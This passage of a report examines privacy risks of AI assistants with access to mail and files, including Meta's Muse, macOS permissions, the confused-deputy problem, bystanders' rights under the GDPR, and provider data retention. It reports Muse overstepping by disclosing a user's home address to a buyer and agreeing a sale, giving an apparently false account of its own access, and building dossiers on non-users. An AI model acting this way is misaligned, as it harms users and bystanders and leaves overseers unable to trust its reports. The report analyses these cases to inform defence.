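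The tests support Meta's claim that Muse probably couldn't have opened the database without Full Disk Access. They don't explain why the connector was on after Aten had declined it, and they don't cover other routes to the same messages. Reuters later demonstrated one such route on a Mac, although with Signal, and there is no evidence that Muse used it on Aten's computer.

Muse told Aten that it had read his notifications, but Reece considers this explanation a hallucination. In November, Meta employees similarly could not tell whether messages apparently meant for other people were real or invented. Reuters couldn't establish this either, and Meta said that many of the incidents were hallucinations it had since fixed. An assistant's account of its own access may be false, so an investigator needs records from the operating system or the connected service.

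The Mac's privacy settings are also an incomplete record of what apps can access. They don't show the access an app gains when the user opens a file with it, even though that access can outlast the session (Tsai, *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*).

### Apple's notice and macOS 27.3

On October 2, 2026, Apple announced that it would restrict Full Disk Access. Without naming any company, it warned that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding", and that more autonomous agents would increase the risk. In the notice, which Heer reproduces, Apple also said that access to a communication app can compromise the privacy of the people the user writes to.

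The controls appeared in November, in the second test version of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new procedure. When a user adds an app, the default button is now "Choose Folders". To give the app access to everything, she has to click "Bypass System Protections", click a red button for each type of data, turn the access on and enter her password.

Apple also split the broad control setting into one for assistive technology and one for apps that automate tasks. For example, a user can let an automation app control Mail but not Messages. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that users can require an app to ask every time, and that an indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another. Some early testers found the indicator annoying and wanted to hide it.

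Pandey (2026) reports in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that a December test version went further by letting apps request specific sensitive folders. Tsai had complained that apps could not tell macOS which folders they needed. The prompts also show how many emails or messages the app could reach, according to Levytam (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders*. This number seems more useful than another general warning because it describes the user's own data.

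These are improvements, but they wouldn't have protected Tom, because choosing folders separates mail from tax records but not Priya's emails from Tom's. Tsai also points out that the November version had no read-only option. The changes apply only to new requests, so an assistant that already has Full Disk Access keeps it.

Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, notes that Siri, Apple's own assistant, has comparable access without going through the same steps or appearing in the Full Disk Access list. Heer worries that platform owners could use privacy arguments to hold back competitors. Whatever Apple's motives, an analyst should draw Siri's data flows as carefully as Muse's.

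### The confused deputy

Broad access is more dangerous when a program takes requests from several people. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and users could tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

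Hardy's compiler had both its own authority and that of the user who ran it. When it opened a file, it could not specify which authority it was using.

Muse was in a similar position when it sold Matt Robb's keyboard. The buyer was not permitted to read the pickup address in Robb's profile or write from Robb's account, but he could message Muse, which was permitted to do both. According to Robb, the buyer simply asked for the address, and Muse used Robb's authority to give it to him.

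The "always allow" grant made this possible by combining permissions that Robb would probably have wanted to keep separate. The assistant needed to read the address to plan a pickup, but disclosing it and accepting an offer were commitments. If each had required its own permission, Robb would have had a chance to stop the sale.

Finer permissions would not have prevented every mistake, because least privilege limits the damage poor judgement can do but doesn't improve the judgement. For another item, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. Muse needed permission to negotiate in order to do this task, and it negotiated badly.

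Standing access to many accounts makes the problem larger. Ruth's assistant can read three accounts and can send data out through a search engine, a booking service and email, so there are nine routes by which her data can reach an outside party. Connecting a fourth account would make twelve. Each consent screen covers a single account, so she never sees these routes described. In a prompt injection attack, somebody exploits them on purpose.

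Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that also grants permission to use the file. The user would have to supply a capability for the debugging file. She had none for the billing records, so the compiler could not have overwritten them by mistake. Similarly, an assistant would answer a buyer using only the rights appropriate to that conversation. This is difficult in an ordinary agent loop, where the model works from a single text that mixes different sources and the surrounding software holds every access token.

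### What revocation does not undo

Ruth can disconnect the assistant in her Google account settings, which cancels the refresh token. With some services, an access token already in use may keep working until it expires, typically within an hour or two. After that, the assistant can't fetch anything new from the account.

An assistant may still have data it fetched before a user revoked its access. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history within a second, and that there is "no taking back" data it has already seen. A user can stop one of OpenAI's dots from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information that has already passed between them. The user has to request deletion separately, and their right to it can depend on where they live.

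Even if the provider deleted all its data, the search company, the restaurant and Priya would still have the information they had received. Robb largely disconnected Muse from his apps after the sale, but the buyer still knew where he lived.

Revoking permission may not always cut off an app's access on a Mac either. Tsai's *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* relays a 2023 report that several apps could still open the Mail folder after the user had withdrawn Full Disk Access. Apple said it could not identify a security issue. This is one person's report about older versions of macOS, but it is a reason to test revocation during a privacy review.

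### Whether people read permission prompts

All these grants depend on a person looking at a screen and deciding. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, examines how well this works. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, much as an OAuth screen lists scopes before anyone has used the connector. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation. In an online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant.

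People don't ignore every warning, though. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a warning's design matters, and that Apple's red buttons could deter some people. Viticci, however, expects experienced users to click through them "happily".

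The best-known figure for agents comes from Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they approve without reading, since most of the requests may deserve approval. A better test would insert harmful requests and count how many users caught them. Still, someone who approves nearly every prompt has little reason to study the next one carefully.

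Many users eventually turn off approval prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work. That seems reasonable for a programmer at a desk, but watching offers much less protection with an assistant like Muse, which keeps working after its user has closed the app.

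Prompts work best when they are rare and concern something the user can judge. For Robb, one such prompt would have been "Give your home address to this buyer now?" Letting the user review a drafted message before the assistant sends it can help for the same reason.

### Narrower and shorter grants

A better grant for Ruth's task would cover Priya's emails from the past month and expire on Friday. OAuth can already express this through a 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which lets an app specify exactly what access it wants, such as one payment of a given amount to a given account. But a mail service would have to define and enforce the equivalent details for email, and the standard Gmail and Graph scopes contain nothing like them.

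Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, a design that works without the mail service's cooperation. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, the software creates a temporary agent and discards it afterwards. A data minimiser decides what the temporary agent receives. In Ruth's case, the minimiser could pass on only Priya's free days and Ruth's busy times, so the agent that searches for restaurants would never have Tom's news to leak. The researchers report that the design substantially reduced privacy risks while the agents remained useful.

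However, the part of the system that does the selecting would still have access to the whole mailbox. AgentSandbox protects Tom from the restaurant and the search company, but not from Ruth's provider if the provider runs the persistent agent.

Users also have to spend time renewing grants that expire. In 2024, Apple planned to make Mac users renew screen recording permissions every week. 9to5Mac (2024) reported an uproar, and Apple reduced the frequency to monthly before release. A grant that ends with the task doesn't need to be renewed on a schedule. This works better for a short task, such as booking lunch, than for an always-on agent, whose task never ends.

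### Giving the agent its own identity

Most assistants act under their users' identities. When Ruth's assistant sends an email, it comes from Ruth's address, and Priya can't tell whether Ruth or the assistant wrote it. With a separate agent identity, the assistant has its own account, and Ruth can give that account access to a shared calendar or a single folder. The records then show which actions were the assistant's and which were hers, and she can close its account without changing her own. If Muse had written to the buyer under its own name, the message "Yep, I'm here!" would at least not have appeared to come from Robb.

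*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent could prove that it acts for someone. The proposal extends OAuth and a related login standard with three credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that the user authorised the agent, within stated limits and for a stated time. A booking service could check all three before accepting a reservation. The paper also proposes translating a user's plain-language instructions into precise access rules that software can enforce and people can inspect.

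Standards bodies have addressed parts of the problem. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, requires each server to accept only tokens issued for that server and not to pass those tokens to other services. This prevents one kind of confused deputy. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard that South and colleagues extend, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing standards work for an agent inside one organisation but leave gaps when agents work across organisations or delegate to each other.

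Authenticated delegation proves who gave a permission, but not that the permission was wise. A valid token could have recorded Robb's "always allow". Authenticated delegation can also reduce privacy. If every restaurant and shop receives a credential that identifies the user behind the agent, they can link her activities more easily, and she will find it harder to deny any of them. A service that only needs to know that somebody authorised the booking should not receive her full identity.

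### Letting software decide

If people approve almost everything, a provider can let software make the routine decisions and ask people only about unusual ones. Anthropic's auto mode does this for Claude Code. A second model examines proposed actions that could do harm and blocks those that exceed what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision.

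Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower. It is probably an improvement on turning all prompts off, but not necessarily on reading them.

Judging an email may be harder than judging a command to delete files, because the harm depends on what the sender and recipient expect of each other. AgentSandbox tries to learn these expectations by adjusting its data-sharing policy after each task, using a reward for both privacy and task success. If the reward favours task success too heavily, the policy may end up sharing too much. An automatic check on Robb's sale would have had a more immediate problem, because the clearest evidence of what he wanted was his "always allow" setting, which supported giving the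 buyer his address.

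## People whose data the assistant reads without asking them

Every permission described so far came from the user. Ruth let her assistant read her mailbox, but Priya, Tom and the 21 other people whose emails it retrieved for one lunch gave no permission. They probably don't know the assistant exists and would have little idea whom to ask about it.

### Why a mailbox is mostly other people's data

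Other people wrote all 40 emails that Ruth's assistant retrieved. Her sent mail contains other people's words too, because replies usually quote the messages they answer. Emails also describe people who aren't part of the conversation. If Tom mentions that his wife has taken unpaid leave to look after him, the assistant receives information about her job as well as his health.

Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia named this situation in *Interdependent Privacy: Let Me Share Your Data* (2013). Privacy is interdependent when one person's privacy depends on what other people decide. Biczók and Chia studied Facebook apps, which at the time could ask a user for data about the user's friends, such as their birthdays and locations. The best-known case came to light in 2018. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook estimated that data on up to 87 million people may have reached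 Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

The person who decides to share the data gets the benefit, but other people lose privacy too. Yu Pu and Jens Grossklags asked people to choose between hypothetical apps that differed in price and in the data they took. Participants valued their own data considerably more than a friend's. Ruth is in the same position as those participants, since she gets a restaurant booking in return for access to her mail and Tom gets nothing.

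Even careful people can't do much to stop an assistant from reading their data in someone else's account. Benjamin Mako Hill, a researcher who ran his own mail server, checked in 2014 how much of his correspondence Google had anyway. More than half of the emails he had replied to in the previous year came from Google's servers, because his friends and colleagues had accounts there.

Reuters's test with Signal showed that encryption doesn't help once an assistant can read messages on the recipient's device. Signal's president stresses this weakness in The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* cites a 2025 analysis of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly takes screenshots on a PC. Recall captured disappearing messages, so the recipient's computer could keep them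 after they were deleted from the chat.

### Whether the user can consent for them

Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that".

The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a more general version of this objection in *Privacy Is Power* (2020), before assistants like Muse existed. She argues that privacy is collective as well as personal, because data about one person usually reveals something about others. Someone who takes a home DNA test, for example, also gives away information about their parents, siblings and children. Véliz therefore rejects the idea that people own their personal data and may trade it as they like.

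Requiring everyone concerned to agree would stop people from keeping a diary or an address book. People who write to Ruth accept that she will read their emails, keep them and sometimes mention them to others. Contextual integrity offers a more workable test, which is whether information is used in line with the norms under which it was shared. Tom probably expected Ruth to remember his chemotherapy, and perhaps to tell a mutual friend. He had no reason to expect that a company would copy the news while helping her to find a restaurant.

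Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, consent is one of six grounds for processing personal data, so an organisation can often process someone's data without it. But an organisation that relies on consent needs it from the person the data is about, so Ruth can't consent on Tom's behalf by clicking "Allow".

### What can go wrong for a bystander

The simplest harm is exposure. Tom's diagnosis reaches the provider, and the assistant could carelessly reveal it to Priya. Even if no one at the provider reads it, someone could steal the provider's copy.

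Profiling goes further because it turns scattered remarks into a description of a person. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Muse keeps pages on people who appear in a user's chats, messages and emails, including people who don't use Muse, and updates the pages every hour. They record how the user met each person, their shared interests and disputes, and "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, cites a Wired report that Muse's instructions call for a "page for every person in the user's life".

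Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It replied that Muse remembers information about others that users choose to share, so that it can be helpful. Grantham-Philips adds that, according to Meta, Muse also uses public information to learn about the people a user deals with. A page about Tom could therefore combine what he told Ruth in confidence with what anyone can find about him online.

A provider could build a much fuller profile of someone from several mailboxes than from one. Suppose Tom has told one friend about his diagnosis, another about trouble at work and a third about missed mortgage payments. If all three use the same assistant, its provider may have all of this information, though none of the friends does. There is no evidence that Meta combines mailboxes in this way, and it says that it doesn't share a user's data with other Muse agents or its advertising system. TIME found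 that Muse agents send Meta general lessons from their conversations, such as when nudges work best, after removing names and other identifying details. This shows that some information leaves individual accounts, but not that Meta uses it to build shared profiles of people like Tom.

Some users have also promised to keep other people's information confidential. Ruth may have signed an agreement not to reveal plans for a new office at Priya's employer. Lawyers and doctors have stricter duties. The American Bar Association concluded in 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and that a standard clause in the client's contract is not enough. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a clinic needs a specific contract with any company that handles patient records for it. A doctor who connects a work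 mailbox to a personal assistant app is unlikely to have such a contract with the app's provider.

The remaining harm is that bystanders can't object. Tom would have to know that Ruth uses an assistant, and which one, before he could complain about it. Meta told TIME that each person controls their own Muse and can tell it to forget things, but this gives control to Ruth, not Tom. Privacy International wants detailed permissions, audits and easy access to stored data, but these would also help the user much more than the people who wrote the messages.

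### Who is responsible for Priya's data

The GDPR, which the UK has kept in a similar form, places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions.

Ruth's practice is the controller of the personal data used to arrange her lunch with Priya, who is a client. The provider is a processor while it searches Ruth's mail and books the table. The AEPD takes this view of organisations that buy an entire agent as a service, and compares the agent's provider to a travel agency that makes bookings for a company.

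The provider becomes a controller under the GDPR when it uses the same data for its own purposes, such as training a model. Muse's shared lessons probably belong in this category, since Meta told TIME that it uses them to improve the product. Removing the names first doesn't avoid the issue, because somebody has to process the personal data to remove them.

| Who | Lunch with Priya as a client | Lunch with Priya as a friend |
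|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Controller | Probably exempt |
| Provider, carrying out the task | Processor | Processor or controller, depending on how much it decides |
| Provider, improving its product | Controller | Controller |
| Restaurant, keeping its own booking records | Controller | Controller |

The AEPD expects a controller to document the data flows and identify the role of every outside party. An analyst who has a data flow diagram has already done part of this work. The AEPD also warns that agents can extend processing to people who should not have been involved. Tom is one of them, since the practice has no business reason to process any data about him.

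The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reached similar conclusions in January 2026. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, it rejects the idea that an organisation can blame its agent and considers it essential to identify at least one controller. It also expects suppliers to build in good governance before they sell an agent to the public, because most people lack the knowledge to do this themselves.

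### Purpose and minimisation

A controller may process only the data it needs for a specific purpose. The ICO worries that organisations will define an agent's purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do. "Helping Ruth with her work" would justify reading almost all her emails, while "finding a date for lunch with Priya" would justify reading very few. The ICO also says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

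Some companies told the ICO that agents work better when they have more context from the start. For open-ended tasks, this creates a trade-off with privacy. If Ruth asked for help with a difficult week, the assistant couldn't know in advance which emails mattered.

The lunch is an easier case. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list, which one could do by asking the organiser about that employee instead of downloading the whole list. Similarly, Ruth's assistant could have searched only for emails from Priya's address. It would have found all three useful messages without retrieving Tom's, even though its permission scope covered the entire mailbox.

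However, the AEPD points out that using an agent doesn't always mean processing more data. The extra risk comes from how an organisation sets up the agent. An organisation that replaces an administrator with its own agent, using the same services for the same bookings, may process exactly the same data as before. It could also reduce the data that outside services collect, if the agent prevents them from tracking individual employees.

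### The household exemption

If Priya were only a friend, Ruth would probably have no duties to her under the GDPR. The law does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", which can include private letters and address books.

The EU's Court of Justice has kept the exemption for purely personal or household activities narrow. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden had published a web page about her colleagues. The court held that the exemption did not cover publishing their details to an unlimited audience. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had installed a camera to protect his home, but it also filmed the street and the house opposite. The court held that this was not purely personal, because the camera monitored a public space.

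A private lunch invitation resembles neither case, so the exemption should apply. Ruth's mailbox is harder to judge because it contains both work and personal emails. Tom wrote to her as a friend, but the assistant retrieved his email for a business lunch. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the exemption applies when Ruth reads Tom's news herself, but not when her practice's software processes it to arrange a meeting with a client.

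The exemption covers Ruth but not her provider. According to the GDPR's introduction, the law still applies to companies that supply the means for personal activities. But the duties to inform people and answer their requests fall mainly on controllers. If Ruth is exempt and the provider is only her processor, Tom may have no controller to contact.

The AEPD leaves this problem open. Its guide excludes domestic use of agents, although it acknowledges that such use may also raise compliance issues. This exclusion is large because many Muse users are managing their private lives.

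There is a good argument that Meta is a controller for the pages about users' contacts, because it wrote the instructions to create them and so decided that Muse should collect this information and what the pages should contain. A 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes on the people they visited supports this view. The Court of Justice held that their religious community could be jointly responsible because it organised and encouraged the visits, whether or not it could read the notes. By the same reasoning, Meta could not avoid responsibility just by keeping each user's data on a separate virtual computer. A court might reject the comparison, though, since preaching from door to door is quite different from running software for someone.

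The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has dealt with a similar problem in banking. A budgeting app that reads a customer's bank account also receives data about everyone who paid the customer or received money from them, whom the EDPB calls "silent parties". Under its 2020 guidelines, the app may have a legitimate interest in processing their data to provide the service the customer requested, but it generally can't reuse the data for other purposes. If Ruth asks her assistant to arrange lunch with Priya, the same approach would let the provider read Priya's free days for that purpose, but not build a profile of Priya or use her emails to train a model.

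The ICO presents its report as early thoughts. For 2026, it planned public consultations on automated decisions and profiling, and workshops with companies that make agents. The rules on automated decisions matter when an agent rejects a tenant or a job applicant, but they offer little help to someone whose email turns up in a restaurant search. The question has become more urgent in Britain because Muse launched there. TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’* reports that regulators are watching where Muse's data goes.

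### Telling people whose data came from elsewhere

A controller must tell people what it does with their data. If it gets the data directly from them, it must tell them at the time. If it gets the data from another source, it must usually tell them within a month, or sooner if it contacts them or passes the data to someone else before then.

Priya sent her free days to Ruth, so Ruth's practice should already have given her a privacy notice. According to the AEPD, an organisation that sends personal data to another company's generative AI service must inform both the agent's users and the people the data is about. Ruth could do this with a sentence in her practice's privacy notice to clients.

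The provider got the same information from Ruth, so if it acts as a controller, it has to inform Priya separately. It would also have to inform the other 22 senders and the people who appear in their messages, such as Tom's wife. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organisation is using their information, and notes that this can stop them from exercising their rights.

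Writing to all of them would cause privacy problems of its own. The provider would have to collect contact details for people who appear only in passing, and each notice would reveal that Ruth uses the assistant. The GDPR makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but a controller relying on it must still protect people's interests, for instance by publishing the information. A public page explaining how an assistant handles non-users' data would be a modest step, though Tom would have to know to look for it.

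### Tom's illness

The GDPR treats health data as a special category, along with data about matters such as religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Processing it requires an additional justification from a short list, which does not include a legitimate interest in arranging lunch. Tom's explicit consent would qualify, but nobody has asked him for it.

The category of sensitive data is broad. In *Lindqvist*, the volunteer had written that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time, and the court treated this as health data. The court's 2023 decision in a case between Meta and the German competition authority has more serious consequences for assistants. It held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set unless one of the justifications applies. The results of a search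 that returns 40 emails, including one about chemotherapy, look very much like such a set.

A strict reading would also cause trouble for ordinary email services, which store messages about illness too. Courts may therefore look for a way to distinguish an assistant from a mail server, or rely on the household exemption where they can. Until they do, it is safest to keep sensitive emails out of the results.

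The ICO points out that an agent can also infer sensitive facts that nobody stated. If Tom wrote only that he was at the hospital every other Friday and would have no appetite afterwards, a model could easily guess that he was having chemotherapy. The ICO recommends that organisations assess this possibility before they use an agent, and suggests technical limits on such inferences.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite its operator's efforts to avoid it. The operator would have to remove any such data it finds or, if removal would take disproportionate effort, stop the system from using or disclosing it. The exception suits a medical record that ends up in a training set by accident better than an assistant designed to search personal mail.

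### Access, erasure and objection

Priya can ask Ruth's practice for a copy of the personal data it has about her, and the practice normally has a month to respond. Her data may be in the assistant's memory and logs as well as in the mailbox. The AEPD says organisations must design these systems to handle such requests. It also notes that logs may contain data about people who should never have been included. A search limited to the practice's clients would therefore miss Tom.

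A full copy could harm someone else's privacy. The practice's records might include Ruth's comment that Priya's employer pays late, or a message in which a colleague criticises Priya. The GDPR allows a controller to protect other people's rights when it provides a copy. Someone therefore has to review the results, and if the assistant does this, Ruth should check its work.

Priya can also ask for erasure. Ruth may refuse to erase records that the law requires her to keep, but she has much less reason to keep a note in the assistant's memory about Priya's favourite restaurants. When a controller erases data, it must usually tell the recipients, which here include the restaurant, where Priya's name may still be in the booking notes. If the practice relies on a legitimate interest, Priya can object, and the practice must stop the processing unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

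Requests to the provider are harder because it would have to search other people's accounts and verify that the person asking is Priya. Otherwise, anyone could use her name to find out what data her friends' assistants have about her. Meta plans to offer encryption that would prevent even Meta from reading Muse's data. This would protect Priya from the company, but it could also prevent the company from finding her data when she asks for it.

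### Weaker protection in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party to a message can usually consent to its interception, so Ruth's permission would normally be enough. California requires consent from every party, although its wiretapping law applies more clearly to messages in transit than to those already in a mailbox.

California's consumer privacy law gives residents the right to have a business delete data it collected from them. If Priya lived there, the provider could argue that this right did not apply because it had collected her emails from Ruth rather than from her. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which helps bystanders most when a provider has broken a promise about their data.

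### The comparison with spam filters

Email services have processed bystanders' messages for decades. A spam filter examines every incoming email, and a search index records its words so the recipient can find it later. Few people think the recipient should ask the sender before using either one. If this is acceptable, objecting when an assistant reads the same mailbox may seem inconsistent.

The comparison with older software shows that automated reading alone does not make something a privacy violation. The comparison works best when an assistant does roughly what that software did. If Ruth asks which days Priya is free, and the assistant finds Priya's email and shows Ruth the answer, the result is close to an ordinary search. Priya wrote the email so that Ruth would have that information.

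Spam filtering has a much narrower purpose than an AI assistant. It determines whether a message is delivered, and helps honest senders, whose emails might otherwise be lost among the junk. European regulators accepted virus and spam filtering in 2006 as part of an email provider's duty to keep its service secure, but this reasoning doesn't extend to an assistant that uses Tom's email to plan Ruth's week.

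People without Gmail accounts sued Google in California because it scanned the emails they sent to Gmail users and used them to select advertisements and build user profiles. Google argued that the scanning was part of its ordinary business. In 2013, Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the main claims. She did not accept that people consented to the scanning simply by writing to a Gmail address, and she limited the exception for ordinary business to interceptions that help deliver email or are incidental to delivering it. The ruling came early in the case, and the court later refused to let it proceed as a class action. Google stopped using the content of Gmail messages to personalise advertisements in 2017.

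A stronger comparison is with Ruth herself. She could have forwarded Tom's email to a colleague or mentioned his illness to Priya, and Tom relied on her discretion when he wrote to her. But Ruth would have had to decide to do either, whereas nobody considered Tom before his message went to the provider.

Whether an assistant is comparable to older software that reads email, such as spam filters and search indexes, depends on what it does with a message after reading it. An assistant that finds the sender's free days and then discards the message is only a little more intrusive than a search box. One that sends the sender's details to other companies needs a better justification, and one that maintains an hourly profile of the sender does something that spam filters and search indexes never needed to do.

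## What the company running the assistant can see

Ruth's provider had a copy of Tom's email before her assistant used it. What happens to that copy depends on the provider's rules, its staff, its security and the courts that can give it orders. Ruth's diagram therefore puts the provider on the far side of a trust boundary, as a party with its own interests.

Cryptographers have a standard model for a party like the provider, called "honest but curious". Such a party follows the agreed procedure but may keep and study everything it receives. An analyst can use this model without accusing Meta or OpenAI of anything. She lists what the provider could learn while keeping all its promises, then separates the limits that rely only on those promises from the limits the provider couldn't break even if it tried.

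### Where the copies are

A request to an assistant travels over an encrypted connection, but the encryption ends at the provider's servers because the model needs readable text. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, updated in August 2026, an attached file or screenshot can start uploading before the user sends her message.

The next copy is on the agent's cloud computer, a virtual machine that stores the user's data and the credentials for every service she connects to Muse. Meta keeps each machine separate, so Priya's Muse couldn't reach Ruth's data, but this doesn't keep Meta out. David Singleton of Meta has said that company policy forbids access to users' Muse data, but acknowledged that access would be technically possible. Sentinel doesn't keep Meta out either, because it checks what Muse sends to the internet and Meta runs it.

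The cloud computer sends the text to the language model on every pass through the loop. Providers commonly log these requests to look for abuse. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can apply for Zero Data Retention, which OpenAI says keeps customer content out of its abuse monitoring logs. People using consumer apps generally can't get such terms.

### Who reads them

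People read some of this text, though not most of it. Tom's Guide published *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* in September 2026. In its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google warned that human reviewers read some chats and that it could keep those chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted her history. Under its privacy notice for Meta AI on Quest headsets, Meta changes the pitch of voice recordings before people review them. This disguises the speaker's voice but leaves her words unchanged, so a message about Tom's chemotherapy would identify him just as well.

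Providers have a serious safety reason to look at users' sessions. A person planning a cyberattack may spread the work over many sessions, none of which is alarming alone. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic* that Anthropic announced in July 2026 that it would keep all sessions with its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who otherwise had zero retention. Some companies with confidential data objected strongly.

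OpenAI responded in August with a different design, Private Safety Processing, for eligible business customers. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层* (2026) describes an automated system that compares related interactions and gives OpenAI only a narrow signal about the type of activity, without showing its staff the prompts or responses. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in the article, says the two companies disagree over evidence. Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information about it. A provider that promises "zero retention" can therefore discard every prompt and still keep conclusions drawn from them.

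A model trained on a user's emails can sometimes reproduce text from them, even though it doesn't store them as a mailbox does. Opting out of training applies only to future use, and Kaspersky's *Privacy settings in ChatGPT* warns that content already used in training can't be removed from the model. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* argues that training should be off until the user turns it on. The case for this is stronger for an assistant with a mailbox connector than for a chatbot, because the default also determines whether emails from everyone who has written to the user can be used for training.

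### Courts and intruders

A court can prevent a provider from deleting data as it intended. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The duty to save new conversations ended that September. In November, the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million chats with identifying details removed. None of the users was a party to the case. Customers with Zero Data Retention were unaffected because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

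Intruders, too, can only take data the provider has kept. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database of more than a million log entries open to the internet. Some entries contained users' chat history in plain text. An assistant's logs would be worth more to a thief than a chatbot's because they could include tool results from a mailbox or a bank. For both threats, the risk depends more on how long the provider keeps data than on its good conduct.

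### The written terms

The terms of the main assistants differ most in how they treat deletion and data from connectors. The table uses Meta's September 2026 launch announcement for Muse, OpenAI's help pages from June and August 2026, and Anthropic's August 2025 consumer terms for Claude. OpenAI's pages cover ChatGPT and its connected apps, so some questions about dots remain unanswered.

| | Muse | ChatGPT | Claude |
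|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Depends on a setting the user can turn off |
| Data from connectors | Stored on the cloud computer; the announcement gives no separate training rule | Some sources are excluded from training; otherwise the general setting applies | Raw connector content is excluded, but text copied into a chat is not |
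| Normal retention | The announcement gives no period | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to five years if the user allows training |
| After deletion | The user can tell Muse to "forget" a fact | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Removed within 30 days, with longer periods for flagged content |

The exceptions for ChatGPT are broad. OpenAI may keep content for longer if it has removed the link to the user's account, or if it has legal or security obligations. Removing the link protects the account holder better than the people she discusses. If Ruth pasted Tom's email into a chat, his name and diagnosis would still be in the text unless OpenAI removed those too.

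Disconnecting an account from ChatGPT leaves existing chats, saved files and memories in place, and the user has to delete each separately, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, reports that even after a user deletes a chat, a memory summary of what ChatGPT learned from it can last another 30 days.

Muse, too, can forget a fact without erasing its source. TIME found that the message in which a user shared the fact may stay in the chat, and that Muse has instructions not to point this out. Users can also delete their message history, but someone who has just asked Muse to forget something has little reason to think they need to.

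Meta launched Muse in the EU on December 7, 2026. GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) describes three decisions for the user: which accounts Muse can read, whether her conversations can help improve Meta's models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase. Keeping these separate is sensible, since a user could let Muse read her email but refuse to let Meta train on her conversations. However, refusing training would not reduce the amount of her mail on Meta's computers.

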